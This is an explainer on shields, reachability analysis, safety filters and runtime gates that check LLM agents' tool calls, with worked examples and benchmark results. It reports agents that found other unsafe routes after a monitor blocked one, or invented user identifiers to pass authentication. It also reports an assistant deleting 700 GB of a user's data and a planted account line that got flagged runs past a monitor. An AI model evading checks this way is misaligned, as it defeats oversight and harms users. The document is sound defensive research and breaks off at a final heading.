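# Scaling Shields and Reachability Analysis to Agents in Open-Ended Environments

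## What shields and reachability analysis compute

A shield blocks or replaces an agent's action when a model of the environment shows that the action could later lead to a forbidden state. It relies on reachability analysis, which finds the states that can lead to a given set of states and identifies those from which the agent can still avoid that set. Shields come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits. The best-known form of reachability analysis for physical machines comes from control engineering, which applies it to aircraft, cars and robots. The two fields use different terms for nearly the same algorithm.

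Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, programs that respond continuously to inputs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied them to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Some of what the agent tries will do harm, and a penalty afterwards does not undo it. So the researchers asked how to interfere with the agent only when safety requires it. The same question now comes up for agents that browse the web, run commands on people's computers or move objects around a kitchen, but nobody can fully describe the environments of those agents.

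### The agent loop and two ways to model it

In the textbook agent loop, the agent picks an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives an observation of the new state and a numerical reward. Language-model agents run the same loop under other names. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex sends a prompt to the model, which either produces a final answer or requests a tool call, such as a command to run on the user's machine. Codex executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before Codex returns control to the user.

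A shield is meant to keep an agent from executing unsafe actions. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces an unsafe one with a safe one. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. Pre-shielding leaves the final choice to the agent but requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a list. Post-shielding works with nearly any agent, though overriding the agent's choices can slow its learning.

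Checking an action in advance requires a world model, which is any description of how actions change the environment. The standard one is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states $S$, a set of actions, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It also includes a reward, which the shield does not use. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses a delivery drone on a grid as its running example. The wind blows from the southwest. If the drone flies north from cell 4A, it arrives in 4B with probability $p$, and with probability $1-p$ the wind pushes it into 5B, which contains a building.

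Someone who doesn't know or trust these probabilities can remove them from the model, leaving a list of possible outcomes for each action. The analysis then assumes that an opponent picks among those outcomes. This makes the model a two-player game in which the agent's move and the environment's move together determine the next state. Treating the environment as an opponent covers every outcome the model permits, including unlikely ones, even though the wind acting on a drone has no goals. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the model can also be coarse, provided it includes everything the real environment might do.

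### Working backwards from failure

The computation starts from the failure set $F$, the states that count as harmful and that the agent must never enter.

1. Begin a list of dangerous states that contains only $F$.
2. Go through the remaining states. Add a state to the list if, for every action the agent could take there, the environment has some reply that lands on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 with the longer list until a pass adds nothing.

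In symbols, with $\delta(s,a,e)$ for the state that follows when the agent plays $a$ and the environment replies $e$,

$$D_0 = F, \qquad D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\, s : \text{for every } a \text{ there is an } e \text{ with } \delta(s,a,e) \in D_i \,\}.$$

The states left over form the safe set, which the literature on games calls the winning region. From each of these states, the agent has a strategy that keeps the system out of $F$ whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action in a safe state only if the system stays in the safe set under every possible response from the environment. On the drone's grid, the first pass adds cell 4A to the unsafe set, because whether the drone moves north or east, the environment can put it into the building at 5B. The second pass adds the cells from which the environment needs two steps to force a crash, and the third adds those from which it needs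 three.

The shield checks only the next state, but this is enough to keep the system safe indefinitely. Every safe state has at least one allowed action (otherwise it would be on the list of unsafe states), and every outcome of an allowed action is also a safe state, so by induction the system never reaches $F$. The shield also blocks no more than it must. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, call this maximal permissiveness: if an agent already behaves safely in every case, the shield never interferes.

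All the lookahead is built into the safe set. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, before there is anything for a detector of abnormal conditions to detect.

### A disk with four states

Take an agent whose job is to free disk space, and keep only two facts about the disk, whether the files exist and whether a backup exists. That gives four states:

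- A, files and backup exist;
- B, files only;
- C, backup only;
- D, neither, which is the failure state.

After each action the agent takes, the environment may wipe the backup or leave it alone. For example, a cloud subscription might lapse, or another program might clear the folder. The agent has these main options:

| State | Agent's action | Next state if the backup survives | Next state if the environment wipes it | Shield |
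|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wait | A | B | allows |
| A | delete the files | C | D | blocks |
| B | wait | B | B | allows |
| B | make a backup | A | B | allows |
| B | delete the files | D | D | blocks |
| C | wait | C | D | blocks |
| C | restore the files | A | B | allows |

The list of dangerous states starts with only D, and the first pass checks whether any other state belongs on it. In A the agent can wait, and the worst reply leads to B. In B the agent can also wait, because there is no backup left to lose and the files stay where they are. In C the agent can restore the files, and then even a wipe leads only to B. The first pass therefore adds nothing, so the computation stops, and A, B and C are all safe.

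The shield also restricts actions inside the safe set. If the agent deletes the files in A, only the backup remains, and the environment can then wipe it, so the shield forbids the deletion. A plausible rule such as "delete only if a backup exists" would allow it, because a backup does exist in A. That rule checks only the state of the disk when the agent acts, but the loss happens one move later. In C the shield allows only restoring, because waiting would also give the environment a chance to wipe the backup.

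Small changes to the model change the answer. Without the restore action, C goes onto the list in the first pass, because every remaining action there can end in D. If the environment can never affect the backup, deleting in A and waiting in C are both safe. In the model as it stands, the agent is never allowed to delete the files, so an agent with no other way to free space never finishes its job. Worst-case analysis treats a backup service that very rarely fails the same as one that fails every day.

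Agents do delete the wrong things in practice. Habbe (2026), in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, reports that an AI assistant deleted 700 gigabytes of a developer's data while clearing digital junk off a computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the assistant was Anthropic's Claude and the immediate cause was a collision between variables. The four-state model could have helped only if something had first worked out which directory the command would delete.

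### Allowing a little risk

The probabilistic shield puts the probabilities back. Let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of entering the failure set within $h$ steps from state $s$, on the assumption that the agent does the safest thing at every step. It equals 1 for states in $F$. For all other states $x_0(s) = 0$ and

$$x_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s').$$

The sum on the right is the minimum probability of failure if the agent takes action $a$. The shield allows $a$ if this probability is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$ and blocks it otherwise.

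The horizon $h$ is the number of future steps that the analysis covers. Könighofer and colleagues keep it finite because an event with a small chance at every step will eventually happen, so over an infinite horizon the probabilistic shield would be almost as strict as the worst-case one. They suggest basing $h$ on the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes.

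Suppose the environment in the disk example wipes the backup with probability 0.01 after each action. Deleting the files in A now has a minimal failure probability of 0.01, because the environment may wipe the backup immediately, but otherwise the agent can restore the files on its next move. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the shield allows the deletion. It also allows waiting in C, which has the same minimal failure probability for the same reason, and it will allow waiting again at the next step. An agent that waits in C for 100 steps loses everything with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The shield allows each wait because the minimal failure probability is calculated as if the agent will restore the files next, but the agent never does. Könighofer and colleagues accept this as the clear downside of their definition, and Heck and colleagues confirm that standard probabilistic shields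 do not guarantee a bound on overall risk.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) originally set the threshold relative to the safest available action. Its parameter $\delta$ runs from 0, which blocks nothing, to 1, which leaves only the safest actions; at 0.5 an action may carry up to twice the minimal risk. The rule was designed for states where every action is risky. A relative threshold always leaves at least one action there, whereas a fixed $\varepsilon$ may leave none, and the designer then has to supply a fallback, such as braking or landing. In the disk example, however, waiting in A carries no risk, and twice zero is zero, so a relative shield with $\delta = 0.5$ blocks the deletion however reliable the backup is.

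### The drone demonstrations

Könighofer and colleagues tested both kinds of shield on their delivery drone. In the first demonstration, the agent steers the drone across a grid with buildings and a second drone. In the model, the second drone is an opponent that tries to collide with the agent's drone. The agent receives a reward for reaching its target, a penalty for violating safety and a small deduction for every step. They trained one agent with a worst-case pre-shield and one without, and averaged the results over five runs. The shielded agent never violated safety, during or after training, and its learning converged in a fraction of the time. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions too, and reached a similar reward. The shielded agent learned faster because the shield handles the hard part of the task, avoiding the second drone, so the agent only has to learn the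 route.

In the second demonstration, the drone must deliver its package without hitting a building. There is no opponent, but at each step there is a 5% chance that wind displaces the drone, in a direction that varies from cell to cell. The demonstration used probabilistic pre-shields with a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

The number of violations during training fell as the threshold fell. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, the agent learned faster and earned more reward than it did with no shield, and it also earned more than it did with a threshold of 0. The learned paths explain the difference. Without a shield, the agent settled on the shortest and narrowest route, where the risk of hitting a building was relatively high. Thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 still let the drone fly between the buildings, but a little further from the walls. With a threshold of 0, it had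 to fly all the way around them, which was the longest path and brought a lower final reward.

It is unclear how far this generalizes. The authors wrote the rules of both grids themselves, so the shield's model was exactly right, which is the most favourable case.

### From yes or no to a distance

The states of real aircraft and robots are continuous quantities such as positions, speeds and angles, so control engineers use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which does the backward computation over real numbers. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduces the method with an example of two aircraft. The failure set contains every configuration in which the two are within five miles of each other horizontally, the separation that the US aviation regulator requires. One aircraft steers to keep its distance. The other acts as the disturbance, so it steers in the worst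 possible way for the first and may react instantly to the first one's moves. The task is to find the configurations from which the second aircraft can force a loss of separation.

Yes-or-no questions are awkward to solve over a continuous space, so the method replaces the answer with a number. One picks a margin function $g(x)$ that is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it; the distance to the edge of the set, with a minus sign inside, is the usual choice. The value function $V(x)$ is then the best worst-case margin that the agent can secure from state $x$. In other words, it is the smallest margin the system will ever have from there on, if the agent acts as well as possible and the disturbance does its worst. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give the discrete-time equation for it, a Bellman equation (one that defines the value of a state through the values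 of its successors) with an opponent added:

$$V_k(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u} \min_{d} V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}, \qquad V_H(x) = g(x).$$

Here $f$ gives the next state from the current state $x$, the agent's control $u$ and the disturbance $d$, and $H$ is the horizon. For each control, we find the worst next state that any disturbance can cause. The agent chooses the control whose worst case is best. The outer minimum then takes the smaller of that value and the current margin, so a later recovery cannot cancel out an earlier crash. The values are computed backwards from step $H$, and they converge as the horizon grows, typically after finitely many steps. The safe set consists of all states with $V(x) \geq 0$.

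The car and the cliff show the difference between $g$ and $V$. Suppose the car is 20 metres from the edge, so $g$ is 20, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second it needs 10 metres to stop, so $V$ is +10. At 15 metres per second it needs 22.5 metres, so $V$ is −2.5 even though $g$ is still 20. If the disturbance is ice that may halve the braking force, then at 10 metres per second the car needs all 20 metres in the worst case, and $V$ drops to zero, the boundary of the safe set.

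The same equation applies to the disk example. With a margin of 1 for A, B and C and −1 for D, the value is 1 in the first three states, matching the earlier answer. Avoiding a set is one of several tasks that this mathematics covers. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) list five standard ones in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, including reaching a target by a deadline while avoiding obstacles. In each, a positive value means that the agent can succeed despite the worst disturbance, and a negative value means that the disturbance can prevent success.

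### Safety filters

Control engineers' counterpart of a shield is the safety filter. Hsu and colleagues divide it into a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that can take over from the agent, and an intervention scheme, which is the rule for switching between the agent and the fallback or for adjusting the agent's action. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) explains that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability yields both the monitor and the fallback. The value function serves as the monitor, and the policy that maximises it is the fallback. The simplest intervention scheme allows the agent's action if the worst possible next state has a value of at least zero, and otherwise switches to the fallback.

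With this rule, the agent acts freely in the interior of the safe set and loses control only near the edge. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which applies a filter to AI-assisted motor racing, lists this as a main advantage because the rest of the machine's behaviour can stay the same. However, hard switching makes the motion jerky when the agent keeps pushing towards the edge, because the filter overrides it repeatedly. Other filters therefore look for the permissible action closest to the one the agent proposed, and limit how fast the system may approach the edge. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, adds practical conditions that the equations assume are met. The filter must meet the machine's control deadlines, its estimate of the current state must be fresh, and a feasible alternative action must exist.

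A filter does not need the full safe set. It needs only one fallback policy and a small region where that policy keeps the system safe indefinitely, such as the positions in which a robot stands still without touching anything. Before each action, the monitor simulates the agent taking that action and the fallback taking over immediately afterwards. If the fallback would bring the robot safely to rest, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback takes over now, and it is sure to work because it passed the same check one step earlier. Hsu and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds for any agent, provided that the system starts in a state that passes the check. The guarantee does not depend on understanding how the agent chooses its actions, which is a large part of its appeal when the agent is a neural network.

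A small safe set restricts what an agent can do. Hsu and colleagues observe that a robot that never moves is perfectly safe, though it would probably be too limited for some users.

### What the method needs

All of these methods need a failure set, a world model and a computation that finishes. Classical methods assume all three; *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) lists their assumptions as low-dimensional states, known dynamics and a hand-specified failure set. Each of these is in doubt in an open-ended environment, where nobody can list the states, actions and other actors in advance. On the drone's grid, a failure is a cell with a building in it, but for an agent that answers someone's email, the same message may be harmless or disastrous depending on who reads it and what the owner wanted. The world model would have to predict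 the effects of arbitrary commands, web forms and strangers, and because the guarantee holds only relative to the model, a shield will let an agent destroy something the model leaves out. The computation also becomes harder to finish because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts in the model, from four states with the disk's two yes-or-no facts to about a billion with thirty.

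## Stating a harm as a rule that can be enforced

The harm a software agent can do often depends on a whole sequence of actions. An $80 transfer may be fine the first time but alarming if it is the tenth to the same stranger in one day. So the shield's designer starts with a rule about whole runs of the agent, then has to turn that rule into a set of states.

The usual way to state a harm as an enforceable rule is to add memory to the state. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the example of a rule that bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A machine with two states can track this. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" at the first read, where it has no legal move for sending. If we attach this machine to the rest of the model, the failure set is the set of states that a send would lead to after a read.

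### Safety and liveness

Not every rule can be turned into a failure set like this. Think of a run as an infinite sequence of steps (if the agent stops, its last state repeats forever) and of a property as the set of runs that comply with a rule. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, call a property $P$ a safety property if every run $\sigma$ that violates it has a point of no return:

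$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P.$$

Here $\sigma_{\le i}$ is the first $i$ steps of the run and $\tau$ is any continuation. Such a beginning is a bad prefix because the run stays in violation whatever the agent does afterwards. "No message after a file read" is a safety property, and its bad prefixes end with the forbidden message.

No finite run can violate a liveness property, because every finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies it. For example, "the agent eventually answers every email" is a liveness property because the agent may still answer an email however long it has been waiting.

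Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Many ordinary instructions mix the two. "Get the supplier to confirm the price, and order nothing until then" forbids early orders, which is a safety property, and requires the supplier to confirm eventually, which is a liveness property. Only the ban on early orders defines a failure set.

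Schneider later showed that a mechanism that monitors a program and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. The mechanism has access only to the past and the next step, so it must decide to reject a run after seeing a finite part of it. It therefore cannot enforce the rule "nobody waits forever for the printer." The rule "nobody waits more than ten minutes" is a safety property, though that alone does not guarantee that the mechanism can enforce it.

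A deadline may not be enforceable. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions that a mechanism can prevent from those that it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. The paper's example of an enforceable rule forbids logins for three time units after a failed attempt. The mechanism can enforce it by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed. The paper's example of an unenforceable rule requires a delivery within three time units of every request. A tick of the clock breaks this rule if no delivery has been made in time, and the mechanism cannot stop the clock. A rule that an agent must renew a certificate by Friday has the same problem.

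### Payments that nobody can take back

*What Can Be Enforced* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to language-model agents that call tools. A gate intercepts each proposed call before it takes effect and allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. Many of these calls are irreversible, so the gate cannot undo them if it wrongly lets them through.

The gate must be sound and transparent. It is sound if the actions it lets through never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it changes nothing when the agent's proposals comply with the rule. Without transparency the problem would be trivial, because a gate that blocks everything is sound for all the rules discussed here.

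Suppose the rule is "every payment is eventually confirmed" and the agent proposes a payment. If the gate blocks it, it may be interfering with an agent that was about to obtain the confirmation, so the gate isn't transparent. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the money is gone and the rule is broken, so the gate isn't sound. A more sophisticated gate would have the same problem, because the two cases look identical when it has to decide.

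Older work on enforcement handles this with an edit automaton, a monitor that can hold actions back and release them later. It keeps the payment in a buffer until the confirmation arrives. Ray points out that this assumes actions can be delayed. Some can be, such as an email saved as a draft. For actions that can't, the person writing the rule has to use a stricter safety property, such as "no payment without a prior confirmation". Schneider warns that stricter rules may also forbid harmless runs, and this one would block every purchase from a shop that confirms only after it receives the money.

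### An assistant with three rules

Ray's running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money on a user's behalf, under three rules:

- never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list;
- never let the day's transfers to any one recipient exceed a cap;
- after the user revokes access, send nothing more.

All three are safety properties, but they differ in what it takes to check them. The gate needs one bit of memory to check revocation, but to check the cap it needs a running total for each recipient on each day. If the cap is $500 and the landlord has received $450 today, the gate allows a transfer of $50 and blocks one of $51. The date has to come from a trusted clock, because an agent that could set the date could record today's transfer as tomorrow's.

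The rule on personal data can only partly be checked in this way. Looking up the recipient on the approved list is exact, but whether an email contains personal data depends on its meaning, so that part needs a judge, a fallible classifier that decides whether an action breaks a rule. In Ray's experiments the judge is usually a language model that rates a proposed action from 0 to 100, and the gate blocks the action if the rating reaches a threshold. Judges miss some violations and flag some harmless actions, so any proof about the gate holds only to the extent that the judge is right. *Think Before You Act* (2026) combines both kinds of check by requiring a decision model's probability to pass a threshold and using ordinary code to verify facts about the state of the tools.

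Even a perfect judge would leave a gap because, as Schneider observes, information flow is not a property of single runs. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. For example, "See you on Tuesday" contains no personal data, but it reveals a test result if the assistant writes "Tuesday" to the employers of patients who tested positive and "Wednesday" to the others. A gate that checks one run at a time can therefore enforce only a substitute for the real aim. The substitute has to be stricter than the aim to be sure of preventing leaks. It could, for example, forbid all email to unapproved recipients once the assistant has opened a medical record.

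### Which rules a gate can enforce

Suppose the gate gets correct answers to all the yes-or-no questions in its rules. Ray proves that it can then enforce a rule soundly and transparently exactly when the rule is a safety property and a program can recognise its good prefixes, the finite beginnings of runs that have not yet broken the rule. The rule must also permit at least one run. In Ray's main version of the theorem, the program is a finite-state machine with counters for amounts and memory cells for data such as names.

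One direction of the proof constructs a gate that runs the recogniser alongside the agent and refuses exactly those actions that would take the recogniser into a bad state. Every run that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, so the gate blocks every violation. It never interferes with a compliant run, because such a run never reaches a bad state.

For the other direction, suppose that a gate enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Then some violating run $x$ has no bad prefix, so for every $t$ there is a compliant run with the same first $t$ steps. An example of such an $x$ is a payment followed by endless silence. If an agent proposes the actions of $x$ one at a time, then at each step $t$ the gate has received the same actions as in a compliant run, and transparency requires it to allow the action. The gate therefore allows all of $x$, so it is not sound. The gate also serves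 as the recogniser, since we can feed it a finite sequence of actions and check whether it intervenes.

Randomizing the gate's decisions doesn't avoid this limit, because the argument also applies to gates that must be sound and transparent with probability one. Letting the gate substitute actions doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules either, but it can make the gate less annoying if a harmless replacement saves part of the work that a block would have lost.

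### Rules that can never fire

If a rule for an agent has a mistyped condition, it may go months without blocking a call. Ray shows that, for a sufficiently rich rule language, no program can always determine whether a rule could ever block one.

The proof uses the Minsky machine, a minimal computer with two counters. It can add one to a counter, subtract one, or test for zero, and with a suitable program it can compute anything that an ordinary computer can. For any such machine, one can write a rule whose memory simulates it, running one instruction per agent action. The agent breaks the rule if the machine halts. A tool that could always tell whether a rule can be broken would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. This limit applies to analysing rules in advance and does not affect the gate, which only has to carry out one instruction at each step.

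A more restricted rule language makes the analysis possible again. In Ray's version, counters only go up, the rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and each recipient has separate counters. This is enough to express spending caps, rate limits, revocation and "log in before access". Checking whether such a rule can ever be violated is then in PSPACE, which means a program can do it with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the rules, though it may take exponential time.

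If a total never falls and is compared only with a cap of 500, every value above 500 has the same effect, so the analysis can treat them all as 501. Because recipients don't affect one another's totals, a run that breaks one recipient's cap still breaks it after we delete the transfers to everyone else, so the analysis needs to follow only one recipient. The same analysis handles daily caps, since each new day gets a new counter.

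The practical advice is to write rules with totals that only grow. Ray's language excludes a running balance that refunds reduce. It also excludes the rule "a customer's refunds never exceed that customer's payments" because, although both totals only grow, the rule compares one counter with another. Ray notes that such comparisons can bring back the expressive power of counters that go down. A gate can still enforce rules like these, but their author loses the guarantee of an automatic check, so it helps to test them on examples that should be blocked.

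Basin and colleagues found a similar boundary for the different question of whether a mechanism can enforce a given rule. Deciding this is PSPACE-complete for rules that a finite-state machine can recognise, and undecidable for context-free languages, which allow nested structures such as matching brackets.

### Rule checkers for tool calls

Several systems already check tool calls against rules. An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. Progent restricts which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. *VIGIL* (2026) checks the whole sequence of calls against rules about order and history. It uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical and arithmetical constraints have a solution. This is feasible because the recorded run is finite, so a rule about time can be expanded into a plain formula. None of these checks requires simulating the call's effects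 on the world.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that gates can raise an agent's task success, because some of the calls they block would have silently corrupted the records and made the task impossible to complete.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a manual written for human employees. In its business travel example, the agent must check the distance before booking anything, may not book flights under 500 km, and may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat. Language models translate each manual into formal rules once. One model writes the rules, another writes test runs and labels them as compliant or not, and a third settles disagreements. Rules about order are written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "no booking until a distance check", and rules about arguments become constraints for an SMT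 solver. *MENTOR* acknowledges that agreement between the rules and the test runs doesn't prove that the translation is right.

MENTOR then builds a game much like the one behind the worst-case shield. The agent chooses a call and the environment chooses the result. Each position records only which requirements are still outstanding. By working through this game, MENTOR finds the calls that break a rule immediately or make a later breach unavoidable. It looks ahead only through the rules and the possible tool results. For example, the game includes the possibility that a distance check returns less than 500 km, but no information about aeroplanes.

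The manual also contains duties, such as eventually booking the trip, which look like liveness properties. MENTOR handles them with a safety property, "never finish with an open duty". The agent ends its run by making a call that declares the task done, and MENTOR refuses this call while any duty is open. This can't make the agent book anything, so an agent that never fulfils its duty could go on forever. In the tests on MANTRA, one of the benchmarks, the shield therefore stops refusing after 25 calls.

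When MENTOR blocks a call, it also suggests one that the rules permit. If the agent requests business class without an urgent reason, MENTOR proposes the same booking in economy. Anand and colleagues measured the probability that an agent completes a task in compliance with the manual in all of five attempts. These are some of their results for the version that gives its feedback as text:

| Agent | Tasks | No shield | With MENTOR |
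|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | bank | 0% | 76% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | bank | 37% | 80% |
| Qwen3.6 (27B) | bank | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | airline | 34% | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | airline | 55% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | retail | 23% | 26% |

The weaker agents gained most on the bank tasks, and Haiku's gain on the retail tasks was within the margin of error. The suggestions seem to matter a great deal. On one flight-booking task, AgentSpec blocked the business-class request in 13 of 20 runs without offering an alternative, and five runs ended with no flight booked. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as judge, once blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, because it misread the manual as requiring the user's confirmation first. MENTOR did not always score highest. With Qwen3.6 on a set of company-operations tasks, AgentSpec succeeded in 84% of single attempts and MENTOR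 in 79%, although AgentSpec was using rules that MENTOR's translation process had written.

Checking the arguments also exposed failures that a benchmark had counted as successes because its scorer did not check the arguments. In a set of patient-registration tasks, 68% of the unshielded Qwen3 runs scored as successful included a registration whose details contradicted what the agent had just looked up. With MENTOR's text feedback, none of the runs scored as successful had this problem.

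The checker is deterministic, but its inputs are not, because a separate language model, the labeler, turns the task and any free-text tool results into facts such as "500 km or more". The labeler is therefore a kind of judge, and the results can depend heavily on which model does the labeling. On one set of tasks, Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts 80% of the time when GPT-4.1 was the labeler, but 2% of the time when Llama 3.1 was. On the retail tasks, results were slightly better with Llama 3.1.

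### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested rules only on recorded agent runs, which they replayed through MonPoly, an existing monitor for a temporal logic that can refer to elapsed time and to data such as payees. Some recordings came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads, such as emails. Others came from STAC, a collection of 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless one by one and end in a harmful step.

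The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring prior approval for one type of risky action. The five types are deleting things, switching off protections, making payments, sending data out, and changing device settings. At least one rule fired on 70.1% of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o and on 71.8% of the STAC chains. But the rules also fired on 29.3% of the 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, and the researchers consider them suitable for flagging runs for human review, not for automatic blocking.

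These figures are weak evidence about the value of temporal logic. The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, because the user speaks only once, at the start, and has no later chance to approve anything. In these recordings, "no payment without approval" therefore means the same as "no payment", and a list of keywords would have worked as well. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, has more conversation, and in 52.5% of its runs the user gives permission before the agent changes anything.

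A more specific rule did use the history, flagging a transfer only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. On GPT-4o's banking tasks, it flagged 24% of harmless runs, compared with 44% when every payment was flagged, but its detection of successful attacks was also lower, at 70.0% compared with 79.2%. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs by many models, the specific rule cleared 75 that the general rule had flagged.

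Kekatos and colleagues then attacked their own rule. They added one line to each flagged run, formatted like an account record and naming the attacker as a known payee. This line got 94% of the 403 flagged banking runs past the monitor without deceiving the agent. The remedy was to trust a payee only if the name comes from the result of a lookup that the agent itself requested. With this change, the planted line never worked, and the detection and false alarm rates did not change. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get past the monitor.

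In the recordings, a general rule fired before the last harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, typically one call earlier. In 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call, and in the rest none fired. The early warnings came because an earlier call in the same run happened to be of a risky type too, not because the rules predicted the later harm. In STAC, where the harm comes at the end by design, only 11.8% of the chains triggered a rule before the final step. A replay can't show what the agent would have done after a block. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that found other unsafe routes once a monitor had blocked the direct one, or invented user identifiers to get past an authentication check.

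### Checking without a world model

A rule checker needs a record of the calls the agent has made and what the tools returned. It doesn't have to predict what a web form or a shell command will do, so its designer avoids the hardest part of building a shield. Checking is also fast. For caps and quotas in Ray's restricted language, the time per action grows only with the logarithm of the number of recipients on record, and Anand and colleagues found that MENTOR added a negligible delay.

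Whether this is enough depends largely on what happens when the agent does nothing. In Ray's model, a blocked call has no effect on the world, and inaction never breaks a rule. Every state that isn't already a failure is therefore in the safe set, because blocking all calls keeps the agent there. Working backwards from failure would find no other dangerous states. This is also why Ray concludes that ProbGuard, a monitor that predicts violations with a probabilistic model, can't enforce any rules that an ordinary gate can't.

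For emails and payments, it is often reasonable to assume that waiting is safe. But waiting is dangerous when the car is heading towards the cliff, or once the agent has deleted the files from the disk and only the backup is left. A gate that can only block actions cannot restore the files. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, the guarantees of current runtime monitors cover one step or a short horizon.

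Perfect enforcement doesn't help if the rule is too weak. "Delete only if a backup exists" is a safety property that a gate can enforce without error, but it failed to protect the files in the disk example. The rule's author could forbid deletion altogether, but to see that the weaker rule is inadequate, the author has to look ahead, which the gate doesn't do.

Rules about calls can miss harms that nobody thought to write down, and they can also miss effects that the text of a call doesn't reveal. For example, a rule against deleting the home directory can't stop a command like the one that erased the 700 gigabytes unless the checker knows what the command's variables will contain when the command runs.

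## Computing safe actions as the number of states grows

The rule's author has to work backwards from the failure set to discover that "delete only if a backup exists" is too weak. With the disk's four states, this takes a few minutes on paper. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the algorithm's running time is linear in the size of the state graph, so a graph twice as large takes about twice as long. Scaling is still difficult because the graph gets so large.

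### How fast the count grows

A model with $n$ yes-or-no facts has $2^n$ states, so each extra fact doubles the work. Computer scientists call this growth state-space explosion. A computer that checks a billion states per second would need about one second for thirty facts, 37 years for sixty, and 40 trillion years for a hundred. Even a folder with 100 files, each of which either exists or doesn't, has a hundred such facts.

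Continuous variables cause the same exponential growth. The standard way to solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation is to lay a grid over the state space and store one value per cell. Two aircraft flying at the same altitude and at fixed speeds need only three dimensions, two for relative position and one for relative heading, so a grid with 100 points per dimension has a million cells. At the same resolution, a six-dimensional grid has $10^{12}$ cells and a ten-dimensional grid has $10^{20}$, which would take up 400 million terabytes at four bytes per value.

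An agent might read a web page as 500 to 900 tokens, the word fragments that language models take as input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{2300}$ different texts of 500 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only two tokens were plausible at each position, there would still be more than $10^{150}$ possible pages. The page is also only the part of the state that the agent sees. The rest includes the shop's stock and the user's account, which are stored on a server.

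### Dropping facts that don't affect safety

Most of the information in a state is often irrelevant to safety. Jansen and colleagues built shields for the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. The failure set contains the states in which a ghost has caught Pac-Man. Each dot is either present or eaten, so each one doubles the number of states. But the dots affect only the score, which the shield doesn't use. For one maze, the full model has roughly $10^{50}$ states, and the model without the dots has $10^{12}$.

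The analysis stays exact when a fact is left out only if that fact never influences the failure set or the facts that stay in the model. If eating a dot slowed Pac-Man down, the dots would have to stay. Someone therefore has to understand the environment well enough to know which facts are irrelevant.

Könighofer and colleagues report that shields can handle environments with billions of states. They cite a version of the Pac-Man work, but the researchers there did not solve a model of that size all at once. A trillion states was still too many, so Jansen and colleagues had to divide the problem further.

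### Solving the problem in pieces

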